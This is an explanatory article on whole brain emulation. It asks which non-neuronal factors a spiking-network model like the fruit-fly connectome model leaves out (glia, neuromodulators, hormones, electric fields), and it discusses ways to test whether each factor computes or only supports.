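# Glia, neuromodulators, hormones and electric fields: what a spiking-network brain emulation leaves out

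## What a spiking-network emulation contains and what it leaves out

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. The usual reference is Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, but whole-brain models exist for a few small animals. One of the best known, a model of the fruit fly brain, is a spiking network. It contains only model neurons, the electrical pulses they send and the connections between them.

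A living brain also has glial cells surrounding the neurons, chemicals drifting through the fluid between cells, hormones arriving in the blood, and electric fields produced by the neurons' currents. Researchers disagree about which of these an emulation would need.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell with a voltage across its outer membrane. At rest, the inside is some tens of millivolts more negative than the outside. Input from other neurons raises or lowers the voltage, and if it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon usually meets another neuron at a synapse, a very narrow gap. The spike makes the axon release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and binds to proteins called receptors in the receiving cell's membrane.

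Many receptors open a channel for charged atoms and so shift the receiving neuron's voltage within milliseconds, either towards its threshold (excitation) or away from it (inhibition). Other receptors start slower chemical reactions inside the cell that change how it responds to later input. Simple spiking networks represent only the fast effect.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built their fly model from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. It has about 127,400 neurons, and every one of them obeys the same two equations:

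dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. Without input, v drifts back to V₀ with time constant T (20 milliseconds in this model), and this drift is the leak in the model's name. The variable g is the summed effect of recent input, and it decays with time constant τ, 5 milliseconds. When a neuron that sends it input fires, g changes by w after 1.8 milliseconds. The size of w is the number of synapses between the two cells times 0.275 millivolts, and w is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, v returns to −52, and the neuron cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

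With these values, a single incoming spike would have to arrive through roughly 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire, so firing normally takes several inputs close together in time. Shiu and colleagues took the biophysical constants from earlier experiments and models, and tuned only the strength per synapse, 0.275 mV.

Neither equation has a term for a glial cell, for the concentration of a chemical or for an electric field. Neither has a term for position. Two neurons that lie side by side in the tissue but share no chain of synapses have no effect on each other in the model, however close they are. The missing factors would enter the equations at different points:

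- Astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells that wrap synapses and blood vessels, signal through changes in their internal calcium and may alter the strength of the synapses they touch, which would make w vary.
- Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and the small proteins called neuropeptides, change how neurons and synapses respond, so the threshold, T and w would all shift while the model runs.
- In volume transmission, molecules diffuse through the fluid to receptors away from the point of release, so the model would need distances and concentrations.
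- Hormones and other chemicals from the body can shift the same constants slowly, under the control of organs that the model does not contain.
- Through ephaptic coupling, one neuron's electric field nudges the voltage of a neighbour without any synapse, which would add a term to the first equation.

The fly model also lacks gap junctions, pores that join two neurons directly. These are still connections between neurons, so a spiking network can include them without becoming a different kind of model.

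Shiu and colleagues tested this simple model by activating its sugar-sensing neurons and checking whether MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube, fired. It fired in every run, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, so the result depended on the real wiring. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would trigger MN9, and 10 of them made the fly extend the tube. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 produced some extension. Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test agreed with experiment. Without the light-activation screen, where the right prediction was nearly always "no response", the figure is 84%, which is probably a fairer measure of the model's accuracy.

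A cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in real flies, whether experimenters activate it or silence it, but the model predicted no role for it. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. They reduced the activity of a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, and got the same effect as silencing the cells, so the model's error plausibly comes from missing chemistry. The model also missed the role of another cell type, Phantom, which seems to act by inhibiting an inhibitor. This error comes from a simplification within the spiking network: its neurons are all silent until something drives them, so there is no ongoing inhibition for Phantom to lift.

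Shiu and colleagues expect poor results for circuits with extensive neuromodulation. Their model has no internal state such as hunger, and it succeeded on short reflexes, where slow chemical influences probably matter least. A score of 84% or 91% therefore doesn't show how well the model would predict the rest of a fly's behavior.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation more strictly than simulation. In their definitions, a system has an internal state, a rule that updates the state, and a rule that turns the state into outputs. A second system simulates the first if, given a matching starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its update rule is also the same, apart from a relabelling of the states.

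Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would instead retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

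A more recent case shows that realistic behaviour can prove little about a brain model. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and three colleagues, 2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, but the team judged it biologically meaningless because the trained network could make up for whatever the worm's wiring lacked. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) raises a similar complaint about the fly-brain demonstrations that spread online in September 2026, after the release of a wiring diagram for a male fly's whole central nervous system. Several of them put a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, so the connectome itself contributes little.

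A sufficiently flexible model can match the recorded data even if it omits a relevant factor. For example, if astrocytes alter certain synapses and the model has no astrocytes, fitting may find other synaptic strengths that give the right output on those data. The error would appear only under new conditions, such as a drug, a night without sleep or a damaged region.

No emulation could match a brain spike for spike in any case. Brains are noisy and very likely chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grow until two runs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise and its activity is something the original might have done. A factor whose effects disappear into that noise can go. (A weak influence that always pushes the same way is another matter, since it adds up where noise averages out.)

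### Scale separation

An emulation that leaves anything out relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that large or slow dynamics can be predicted without tracking the smaller or faster ones. In their example, one computer can emulate another bit by bit because logic operations do not depend on the details of the currents in each transistor. Turbulence is their counterexample, because small eddies keep affecting large ones, so predicting the whole flow requires tracking all of them.

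Where scales do separate, a modeller can coarse-grain, replacing many detailed variables with a few that still predict what matters. The integrate-and-fire neuron is already a drastic coarse-graining, since it compresses transmitter release, receptor binding and channel opening into the single number w. Whether brains allow coarse-graining is an open empirical question, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if no suitable scale exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They also mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small causes can sometimes affect behaviour.

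Most of the factors that a spiking network omits are slower than spikes, some of them much slower. A hormone level that changes over hours can safely be treated as constant in a one-second run, but not in a week-long run unless its changes turn out not to matter. One way to find out whether a factor's changes matter is to hold it at its average value and see what the system loses.

### What the emulation is for

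Sandberg and Bostrom list success criteria ranging from an inventory of brain parts up to the survival of a particular person. Three of these criteria distinguish the arguments about omitted factors fairly well.

The least demanding of the three standards is behaviour typical of the species, including its full capacity to learn. A stricter standard is the behaviour of one individual, which requires the emulation to keep most of that individual's memories and skills and to resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other. The third is conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had, which Sandberg and Bostrom set aside as too poorly understood to plan for.

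A factor can matter for one of these standards and not for another. An emulation of a generic fly might work with the hunger chemistry of any healthy fly, while a copy of one particular fly might need that fly's own receptor levels. Some theories identify conscious experience with part of the brain's electromagnetic field. If such a theory is right, a digital model might reproduce every action without reproducing the experience.

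The fly model does not yet meet any of the three. A lower level on the list, the "functional brain emulation", must produce basic ongoing activity such as sleep or wakefulness. The fly model arguably falls short of that too, because its neurons fire only when an experimenter stimulates them.

### The 2008 roadmap's levels and estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the level of detail in a brain emulation on an eleven-level scale, adapted from one by the workshop participant John Fiala. Levels 1 to 3 describe the brain as functional modules, connected regions or populations with average activity. Level 4 is the spiking network. Level 5 adds the cell's electrical detail, including its ion channels, currents and state of modulation. Level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, and level 7 adds proteins. Levels 8 to 10 range from protein complexes to single molecules, and level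 11 is quantum mechanics.

Answers to an informal poll at the workshop centred on levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that level 4 was the coarsest that could capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and internal chemistry probably requires level 6 or deeper. The roadmap thanks thirteen participants by name, so the poll reflects the opinions of a small group rather than measurements.

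The scale also measures only one kind of completeness. Going from level 4 to level 5 models each neuron in more detail but does not by itself add an astrocyte or an electric field. Modellers have gone well past the integrate-and-fire neuron. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes a simulated mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer that follows signals through the branches of each cell. Such detail does not establish what else the tissue needs.

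For the other factors Sandberg and Bostrom give separate estimates, which they call informal.

| Factor | Needed for emulation? | Difficulty of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotransmitters and neuromodulators still unknown in 2008 | Very likely | Minor |
| Volume transmission | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Chemical environment of the body | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glial cells | Possible | Minor |
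| Ephaptic effects | Possible | Medium |

The table has no row for known neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom already consider modelling all modulatory interactions probably crucial, given their effects on mood, learning and perception. The word "minor" in the first row looks too optimistic, since their own text calls building quantitative models of these interactions a sizeable challenge. Glia rank low on need because the evidence for their role was thin in 2008. The ranking does not reflect computational demands, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected glial signals to be slow enough to require fairly little computation.

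A bigger weakness is that each factor gets a single likelihood, with no success criterion specified. A rating of "possible" means something different for emulating a generic animal than for emulating a particular person.

### The 2025 report's minimum

Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, neuromodulatory peptides, hormones, gap junctions and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that could prove necessary. They offer no such ranking and say that the relative importance of each remains uncertain.

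*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) grades models on several dimensions of biological detail. For neuromodulation, the grades run from none, through one modulator such as dopamine and then several, to interacting systems with feedback. For cell types, the highest grade is a diverse set, "possibly including non-neuronal cells". The threshold for calling something an emulation at all is much lower. The report's website defines a "minimal brain emulation" by five conditions: it covers approximately all neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, includes a diversity of cell types, uses at least point neurons (integrate-and-fire cells are the standard example) and runs at the timescale of spikes. These conditions don't include neuromodulators or glia, so a pure spiking network could qualify, though the fly model probably fails on cell types because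 it gives every neuron the same constants.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat a model's accuracy as separate from whether it meets the minimum. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Schons, who co-wrote the report, applies the stricter label "biologically faithful" only if a model also has interacting neuromodulatory systems with feedback, non-neural cell types, synapses that grow and disappear, and a virtual body. Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer* grants that no official list of components exists and gives his own, which includes certain non-neuronal cells and hormones. He says no existing model has everything on his list.

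In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran the largest spiking-network simulation, with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, on some 14,000 graphics processors. They inferred the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and limited the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat what an emulation should include as a purely empirical question. They propose to settle it first in worms, larval zebrafish and flies, where one laboratory might be able to collect the wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animal. The chemical measurements are the furthest behind. Fluorescent sensors can detect the release of only a few of the hundreds of known modulatory signals in a living brain.

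## How to tell a computational role from metabolic support

When blood stops reaching the brain, a person loses consciousness within about ten seconds, mainly from lack of oxygen. Neurons use oxygen for energy rather than computation, and a computer has its own power supply, so an emulation seems to need no simulated oxygen. If astrocytes and the chemicals around neurons only provide the same sort of support, an emulation can leave them out too, but some of them may also carry signals.

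### What removal experiments miss

Removing a factor to see what breaks, the obvious test, can't show whether the factor's normal fluctuations make any difference. It compares the factor's normal state with its total absence, which never occurs in a healthy brain.

Removing a part can also make it seem less important than it is. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) gives the example of kidneys. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one usually has no visible effect, even though both were regulating it. Similarly, if a brain has two ways of adjusting a synapse, removing either one could have no visible effect even if both normally contribute.

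### Mutual manipulability

In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a two-way test, mutual manipulability, for whether something is a working part of the mechanism behind a behaviour. Something is a part if changing it changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes it. If neither holds, it is irrelevant, and if only one holds, the test is inconclusive.

Oxygen nearly passes the test. Cutting it off stops thought, and thinking changes oxygen levels, which is how brain scanners locate active regions. Klein (2018) discusses a similar case in *Mechanisms, resources, and background conditions*. Astrocytes store sugar as glycogen. Forming memories uses up glycogen, and depleting it causes amnesia, so glycogen passes the test, though it looks more like the mechanism's fuel than a part of it.

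The 2021 revision by Craver and colleagues is harder to pass. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To show that a certain touch neuron belongs to the mechanism, an experimenter would:

- silence the neuron, touch the worm and find that it no longer backs away normally;
- stimulate the neuron without a touch and find that the worm backs away;
- touch the worm and find that the neuron becomes active as the worm backs away.

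The activity must also be of the same kind and roughly the same size across the experiments. For example, overstimulating the neuron can kill it, but we learn nothing about touch from this because no touch drives the neuron that hard.

Oxygen fails the test for a computational role in two ways. Extra oxygen does not start a train of thought the way current starts the worm moving. Oxygen levels also change only slightly during thinking, whereas the experiment that stops thought lowers them to nearly zero.

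Kastanenka, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2020) warn in *A roadmap to integrate astrocytes into Systems Neuroscience* that the calcium signals experimenters trigger in astrocytes with light or drugs may not resemble natural ones. If an artificial signal changes an animal's behaviour, this shows that astrocytes can influence that behaviour, but not necessarily that they normally do.

Craver and colleagues offer their conditions as sufficient but not necessary. They concede that the conditions miss parts that work by staying fixed, such as the part of a bicycle frame that holds the pedal axle. This gap is fairly harmless for an emulation, because a part that never changes can be modeled as a constant.

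Critics of the basic idea object that a behaviour consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the behaviour first and then watch the parts respond. Craver and colleagues answer that the experimenter only sets off the normal trigger, here the touch, and records what follows. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) also criticise the revised version in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. Much of the dispute is about whether belonging to a mechanism is anything more than having certain causal relations. Someone building an emulation can mostly ignore this question, because the three experiments are ordinary causal tests whatever the answer.

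Klein prefers to sort the factors that pass the test into three kinds. Mechanical parts, like fuel injectors in a car, each do a particular job and persist while doing it. Resources, like petrol, matter for their quantity, and many different parts can draw on the same supply. Background conditions stay constant throughout the process. Glycogen is a resource under this division, and a model needs to track a resource only if the supply can run low enough to affect the result.

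### Causal specificity

The philosopher James Woodward compares a radio's power switch with its tuning dial. Both affect what comes out of the speaker, but only the dial selects among many programmes, so Woodward calls it the more specific cause. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) applies the idea to embryos, where the presence of a single protein can set off the growth of an entire body part. Biologists call such a protein permissive because it allows the process to happen without determining its details, and oxygen is permissive for thought in much the same sense.

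Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this into a quantity. Their measure is the mutual information between interventions on a cause C and the resulting effect E:

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The hat on C means that an experimenter sets C instead of just observing it. H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect before anyone knows the setting, and H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once they know it. Both are in bits, and for outcomes with probabilities p, H = −Σ p log₂ p.

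If thought occurs when an enabling factor is on and not when it is off, an experimenter who sets the factor by tossing a coin has 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome. Knowing the setting removes all of that uncertainty, so the factor's specificity is 1 bit, the most a two-state factor can have, however large its effect. A factor with eight equally likely settings, each with a distinguishable effect, has a specificity of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Noise reduces this. If each setting produces its own effect half the time and the next setting's effect otherwise (with the last setting wrapping round to the first), knowing the setting still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the specificity drops to 2 bits.

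These figures depend on how often each setting occurs, and Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity is not well defined without those probabilities. If the enabling factor is on half the time, it scores 1 bit. If it is on 99.9% of the time, as oxygen more or less is in a healthy brain, the score falls to about 0.01 bits. An emulation of ordinary life needs the natural probabilities because they show how much a factor does convey, whereas equal probabilities give an idea of how much it could.

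Specificity can also mean that one cause has one effect. Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, points out that existing measures mostly capture fine-grained control and neglect this second sense. Oxygen is unspecific in this sense too, since nearly every cell uses it. But so is any chemical that the brain broadcasts to many regions at once, and such a chemical can still carry information. Fine-grained control seems the more useful sense for emulation.

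A high score does not prove that the brain uses a factor as a signal. Temperature changes how quickly ion channels open and close, so an experimenter who warmed and cooled a brain in small steps might measure several bits of information. That would not show whether anything depends on the brain's own small changes in temperature.

### The clamp test and three other substitutions

Someone building an emulation needs to know how crude a stand-in for each factor can be. The four substitutions below go from the crudest to the most detailed. They combine the criteria above and are not an established protocol.

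| Substitution | If the system still works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the factor | Leave it out, unless a backup compensated | Some amount of it is necessary |
| Clamp it at its mean | A constant is enough | Its variation matters, or the mean was the wrong level |
| Replay its time course from another trial | Realistic fluctuations are enough | It has to track what is happening now |
| Replace it with a coarse model | A few summary variables are enough | Finer detail matters, or the model is a poor one |

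The term "clamp" comes from physiology, where a voltage clamp uses an electrode to hold a cell's membrane at a fixed voltage. Here the experimenter holds the factor at its average, so that it is present but no longer varies. Clamping the enabling factor from the worked example in the "on" position changes almost nothing, because it was nearly always on. Clamping the eight-state factor removes up to 3 bits of influence on each trial, and performance should drop if the system relied on them.

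Holding a chemical at its mean level can be misleading. Suppose the chemical acts only above a concentration of 10 units, and is usually at 2 but briefly peaks at 20. Its mean might be 4, and holding it there would amount to removing it. Researchers should therefore try several constant levels before concluding that the variation matters.

In a replay, the factor rises and falls as it naturally would, but its changes don't track current events. For example, an animal might have to remember which of two levers gave food. If its memory fails when a chemical is clamped and recovers when a recording from any earlier trial is replayed, the circuit needs fluctuations of the right sort, which a random generator could supply. If only recordings from trials with the same lever work, the chemical carries information about the lever. If even those recordings fail, the chemical's time course has to fit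 the details of the individual trial.

A coarse model restores this link with little computation by calculating the factor from the emulation's current activity. It might track one concentration per cubic millimetre instead of simulating millions of diffusing molecules. Success would show that scales separate for this factor, meaning its finer detail can be left out, at least in the task tested.

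These tests are hard to run in living tissue. Holding a chemical constant means cancelling the brain's own releases as they happen, and replaying a signal requires a recording, which nobody can yet make for most modulatory signals. Both are easy in a simulation, but a simulation contains only the effects its builder included. If clamping a chemical there does no harm, that may just be because the builder left out the effect that matters.

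### The question for astrocytes

Kastanenka and colleagues ask whether neuroscientists are right to leave astrocytes out of their theories of how circuits compute. Of roughly 3,000 contributions to three computational neuroscience conferences between 2015 and 2017, fewer than 1% included non-neuronal cells. Leaving astrocytes out would be reasonable if they affected circuits only by feeding neurons and keeping the neurons' surroundings stable.

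They define computation as creating and storing representations of things and performing operations on them. Patterns of many spikes meet this definition, but the mechanism that produces a single spike may not. They then set the definition aside and ask a more practical question, whether, beyond metabolic and housekeeping support, processes in astrocytes help circuits produce complex behaviour.

In 2020 they answered that nobody knew. They saw no evidence that astrocytes process information in ways that mathematics can describe. They also knew of no study that had recorded calcium in many astrocytes during a behavioural task and tried to decode the behaviour from it. However, they found hints of simple operations, such as filtering, turning neurons' responses up or down, and responding only when two inputs arrive together.

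Kastanenka and colleagues proposed recording astrocytes and neurons together in an animal doing a reversal task, in which stimulus A brings a reward for a while, then stimulus B does. The animal has to track recent rewards over seconds or minutes, which suits the slow calcium signals of astrocytes better than spikes. They guess that astrocytes might hold this history, and that a few tens of cells would be enough to reveal a trend.

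Decoding the reward history from recorded calcium would be informative, but it could not show that the animal uses the signal. Researchers routinely decode what people are looking at from scans that measure oxygen in the blood. Blood oxygen changes because supply follows neurons' demand, so it would be decodable even if no neuron responded to it. A better test would be to clamp the calcium signals or replay them from before the last reversal. If the animal still switched to the right stimulus, its memory of the rewards would have to be somewhere else.

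### Blood flow, lactate and potassium

Metabolic support and signaling are hardest to tell apart when one substance serves as both. Cells use ATP as fuel, and astrocytes also release it as a signal. Blood flow, lactate and potassium are hard to classify for the same reason.

When a patch of cortex becomes active, its blood vessels widen and more blood arrives within seconds, apparently more than the extra activity requires. The standard view is that this blood supplies the active tissue's metabolic needs. In 2008 Christopher Moore and Rosa Cao proposed the hemo-neural hypothesis, that blood flow also alters how local neurons process information. They suggested it might do this by delivering chemicals, by pressing on the tissue or changing its temperature, or by acting on astrocytes, which would then act on neurons. They predicted that blood flow changes the gain of local circuits (how strongly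 they respond to a given input) and so affects how well an animal detects faint stimuli.

Kastanenka and colleagues report that blood flow begins to respond 1 to 3 seconds after calcium rises in astrocytes. That is too late to shape the first response to a stimulus but early enough to affect the next few. The blood flow response is also fairly local. In the visual cortex of ferrets, individual astrocytes respond to particular orientations and help control blood flow there. Blood flow therefore carries some information about what the animal sees, but that does not mean the neurons use it.

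A clamp could test the hypothesis if it held blood flow above its highest natural level. Holding flow at its mean might starve the tissue at moments of peak demand, so a lack of fuel could explain any drop in performance. If the animal's detection of faint touches still changed with recent activity under the high clamp, blood flow would probably be only metabolic support, and an emulation could leave it out. If that pattern disappeared, the emulation would need a slow variable that adjusts gain in each small region, but it would not need to simulate the blood itself.

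Lactate is a small molecule that astrocytes make from sugar and pass to neurons, which can use it as fuel. Kastanenka and colleagues also classify it as a possible signal. They cite a 2011 study by Suzuki and colleagues on its role in forming memories and a 2014 study by Tang and colleagues in which it excited neurons without entering them. The second finding is stronger evidence for signalling, because lactate has to enter a neuron to fuel it. The memory finding fits either role, since a circuit short of fuel would also form worse memories. Klein cites research in which extra glucose improved memory in elderly people, which suggests that a shortage of fuel sometimes limits memory.

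If lactate is only fuel, an emulation can leave it out. But according to Klein, memory declines gradually as glycogen runs down, so an emulation with unlimited energy might remember things that a tired or hungry animal would forget. A single variable for the energy left in each region could restore this limit. If neurons also have receptors for lactate, the model would need another term for how lactate changes their firing.

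Potassium is a harder case than lactate. Every spike lets some potassium out of the neuron into the narrow space between cells, and astrocytes take much of it up again. If they stopped, neurons would first fire too easily and then fall silent, which looks like a failure of housekeeping. But smaller changes also affect nearby neurons. The voltage at which potassium stops flowing across a membrane depends on the ratio of its concentrations outside and inside the cell. At body temperature, a rise outside from 3 to 4 millimoles per litre shifts this voltage by

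61.5 mV × log₁₀(4/3) ≈ 7.7 mV

The neuron's resting voltage moves by less, because other ions also affect it. Still, neurons in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues rest only 7 mV below their threshold, so a fraction of that shift could matter. Potassium from a busy neuron can therefore make its neighbours more likely to fire, without any synapse between them. Because the same potassium is both waste product and signal, a modeller can't leave out the waste and keep the signal.

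A coarse model is straightforward to write down. For each small volume of tissue it needs a potassium concentration K that rises with the local firing rate r and decays as astrocytes clear it:

dK/dt = a·r − (K − K₀) / τ

Here a is the amount each spike adds, K₀ is the resting concentration and τ is the clearance time. The resting voltage of nearby neurons then becomes a function of K. Running the network with K free to vary, and again with K fixed at its mean, would show whether the variation in K affects the rest of the model. If clearance varies with the animal's state, τ would have to vary too.

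### A difference of degree

Two points may seem to undermine the distinction between computing and support. Griffiths and colleagues' measure is continuous and has no threshold at which support becomes signal. Klein argues that whether something is a part, a resource or a background condition depends on what one wants to explain and over what period. Engine oil is a background condition for a week's driving but a resource over several years, because it degrades.

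Even oxygen can have a computational role, depending on the function being emulated. It is metabolic support when a person reads a sentence, but the nervous system also measures it to control breathing. Sensors in the neck detect when the blood carries too little oxygen and make the animal breathe harder. An emulation with a simulated body would need blood oxygen as an input.

The objection is right that there is no sharp line between computation and metabolic support, but an emulation does not need one. Its builder has to decide whether a given stand-in for each factor is good enough for a given task, and that question can still have a definite answer. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer test provides a tolerance. If a brain's responses to the same stimulus already vary by 10% from trial to trial, and holding a factor constant shifts them by 1% in no consistent direction, the emulation can use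 a constant for that factor.

Whether a factor can safely be held constant can depend on how long the emulation runs and what else the builder has simplified. Two factors may each be safe to hold constant alone because the other compensates, so a model that holds both constant could fail even if each passed its own test. These substitution tests also assess only what a brain does. If metabolism is necessary for having a mind, as some philosophers argue, an emulation could pass every test and still lack one.

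## How astrocytes sense and change synapses

Astrocytes signal with calcium rather than spikes, and these signals can stay within one fine branch or spread through the whole cell. In the hippocampus, a region needed for memory, a single astrocyte touches roughly 100,000 synapses. If its calcium signals alter those synapses, a model in which synaptic strength depends only on the two connected neurons will misrepresent the strength of many connections.

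Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether this happens in a healthy brain. In May 2025, three papers in *Science*, on mice, zebrafish and flies, settled part of the argument.

### From receptor to synapse

The best-understood pathway starts with noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage), which neurons in the brainstem release when an animal is startled or alert. It then runs as follows:

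1. Noradrenaline diffuses to the astrocyte and binds to α1 receptors in its outer membrane.
2. The receptors switch on an enzyme that makes a small messenger molecule, IP3. This opens channels in an internal calcium store, and calcium flows into the rest of the cell.
3. The astrocyte releases ATP into the fluid outside.
4. Two enzymes on the outer surface of cells, CD39 and CD73, cut phosphate groups off the ATP until only adenosine is left.
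5. Adenosine binds to receptors on neurons. In the mouse hippocampus, these receptors are mostly on axon endings and make each spike less likely to release transmitter, so the synapse weakens.

The effects of adenosine and ATP depend on which receptors they act on. In the zebrafish hindbrain, adenosine excites a group of neurons instead of quieting them. ATP can also act before it breaks down into adenosine. Gordon and colleagues reported in 2005 that ATP from glia strengthened synapses.

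Gliotransmission is the release of such chemicals by glia. Besides ATP, the proposed gliotransmitters include glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, and D-serine, which helps one type of glutamate receptor to open. How calcium triggers the release is still an open question (Cheli, Angeliu and Paez, 2026, *Mechanisms and Functional Outcomes of Astrocytic Ca2+ Signaling*).

Glutamate and several other transmitters can also raise astrocyte calcium, but the response changes with age. According to Cheli and colleagues, mGluR5, one of the main glutamate receptors on young astrocytes, declines sharply after the first three weeks of life. Adult astrocytes rely on other receptors, which respond more to bursts of synaptic activity than to single spikes. Results from young animals may therefore not apply to adults.

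This loop takes seconds to minutes, whereas a fast synapse acts within milliseconds. Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, used light to make noradrenaline fibres fire once a second in slices of mouse brain. Nearby synapses weakened within 20 seconds, stayed weaker throughout the ten minutes of stimulation and recovered within two minutes after it ended. The loop is quicker in zebrafish, where Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, found that stimulating noradrenaline neurons stopped the fish from swimming within a few seconds.

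### Noradrenaline and mouse synapses

The paper by Lefton and colleagues in *Science* is the most direct test of whether noradrenaline needs astrocytes to change synapses. The team stimulated a bundle of axons in slices of adult mouse hippocampus and measured the combined response of many synapses. Noradrenaline cut the response to an average of 73% of its starting value, according to the team's data release, *Data from: Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses* (2026).

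In an integrate-and-fire model, this amounts to multiplying the synaptic strength w by 0.73. With the constants of Shiu and colleagues' fly model, a resting neuron would then need about 220 simultaneous synaptic inputs to fire, instead of about 160.

Lefton and colleagues found that noradrenaline weakens synapses in mice by acting on α1A receptors on astrocytes. Deleting the receptor's gene from astrocytes abolished the effect, whereas deleting it from neurons in other mice left the effect unchanged. For some eighty years, the usual explanation had been that noradrenaline acts on the neurons' own receptors.

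One possible objection is that the neuronal deletion was incomplete, since neurons that had taken up the gene-deleting virus carried only 46% fewer intact copies of the gene than neurons that had not. The released data mostly resolve this concern. Noradrenaline normally drives a small current into the receiving neurons, and this current disappeared in neurons with the deletion, though the team tested only two or three mice. In the sending neurons, where a direct effect on transmitter release would have to occur, the team instead activated an artificial receptor of the same signalling class. This strengthened the synapses, whereas noradrenaline weakens them.

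The missing current also shows that noradrenaline acts directly on neurons, so the claim that it works only through astrocytes holds for the strength of these synapses but not for all its effects.

Adenosine was as necessary as the astrocytic receptors. In mice without the enzyme CD73, noradrenaline did not change the synapses, but adenosine added directly to the slice still weakened them.

The team also suppressed the astrocytes' calcium in three ways. One, a protein called iβARK, reduced the calcium response to noradrenaline by 75%, and the synapses then weakened by only 21% of the usual amount. This is closer to the clamp test than to a removal experiment, because the astrocytes were still present, their spontaneous calcium activity hardly changed, and the synapses had normal strength before the noradrenaline arrived. Lefton and colleagues attribute the remaining 21% to calcium that iβARK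 failed to block, but acknowledge that neurons might account for 20 to 30% of the effect. The deletion experiment favours their explanation, because removing the astrocytes' receptors eliminated the effect.

These results come from one type of synapse in brain slices, so they can't show whether disrupting this mechanism changes behaviour. The main experiments also used 20 micromoles of noradrenaline per litre, well above the 3.5 that produces half the maximum effect. Using light to release the tissue's own noradrenaline weakened the synapses only modestly.

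### Zebrafish that stop swimming

Larval zebrafish swim to hold their position in moving water, and they judge their movement by what they see below them. In 2019, Mu and colleagues in Misha Ahrens's laboratory at the Janelia Research Campus used this behavior to study how fish give up. They held a larva in gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it. Normally, each tail flick shifted the stripes as if the fish had swum forward. When the researchers switched this feedback off, so that swimming no longer shifted the stripes, the fish first swam harder and then stopped for tens of seconds.

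Mu and colleagues traced the stopping to noradrenaline neurons that fire when swimming fails. These neurons raise calcium in astroglia, the fish's counterpart of astrocytes, and the astroglia then activate neurons that suppress swimming. The 2019 study did not establish how the astroglia activate the swim-suppressing neurons.

Chen and colleagues, also in Ahrens's laboratory, showed that ATP and adenosine are the missing link. Fluorescent sensors showed that ATP outside the cells rises just after astroglial calcium does. Every astroglial calcium event came with a rise in ATP, whereas neuronal calcium did not reliably predict one. Activating the astroglia released ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons.

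Blocking CD73, the enzyme that completes the conversion to adenosine, made the fish spend less time passive (16 fish in each group). Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, did the same without changing how often the fish struggled beforehand. Releasing extra ATP with ultraviolet light made the fish give up sooner.

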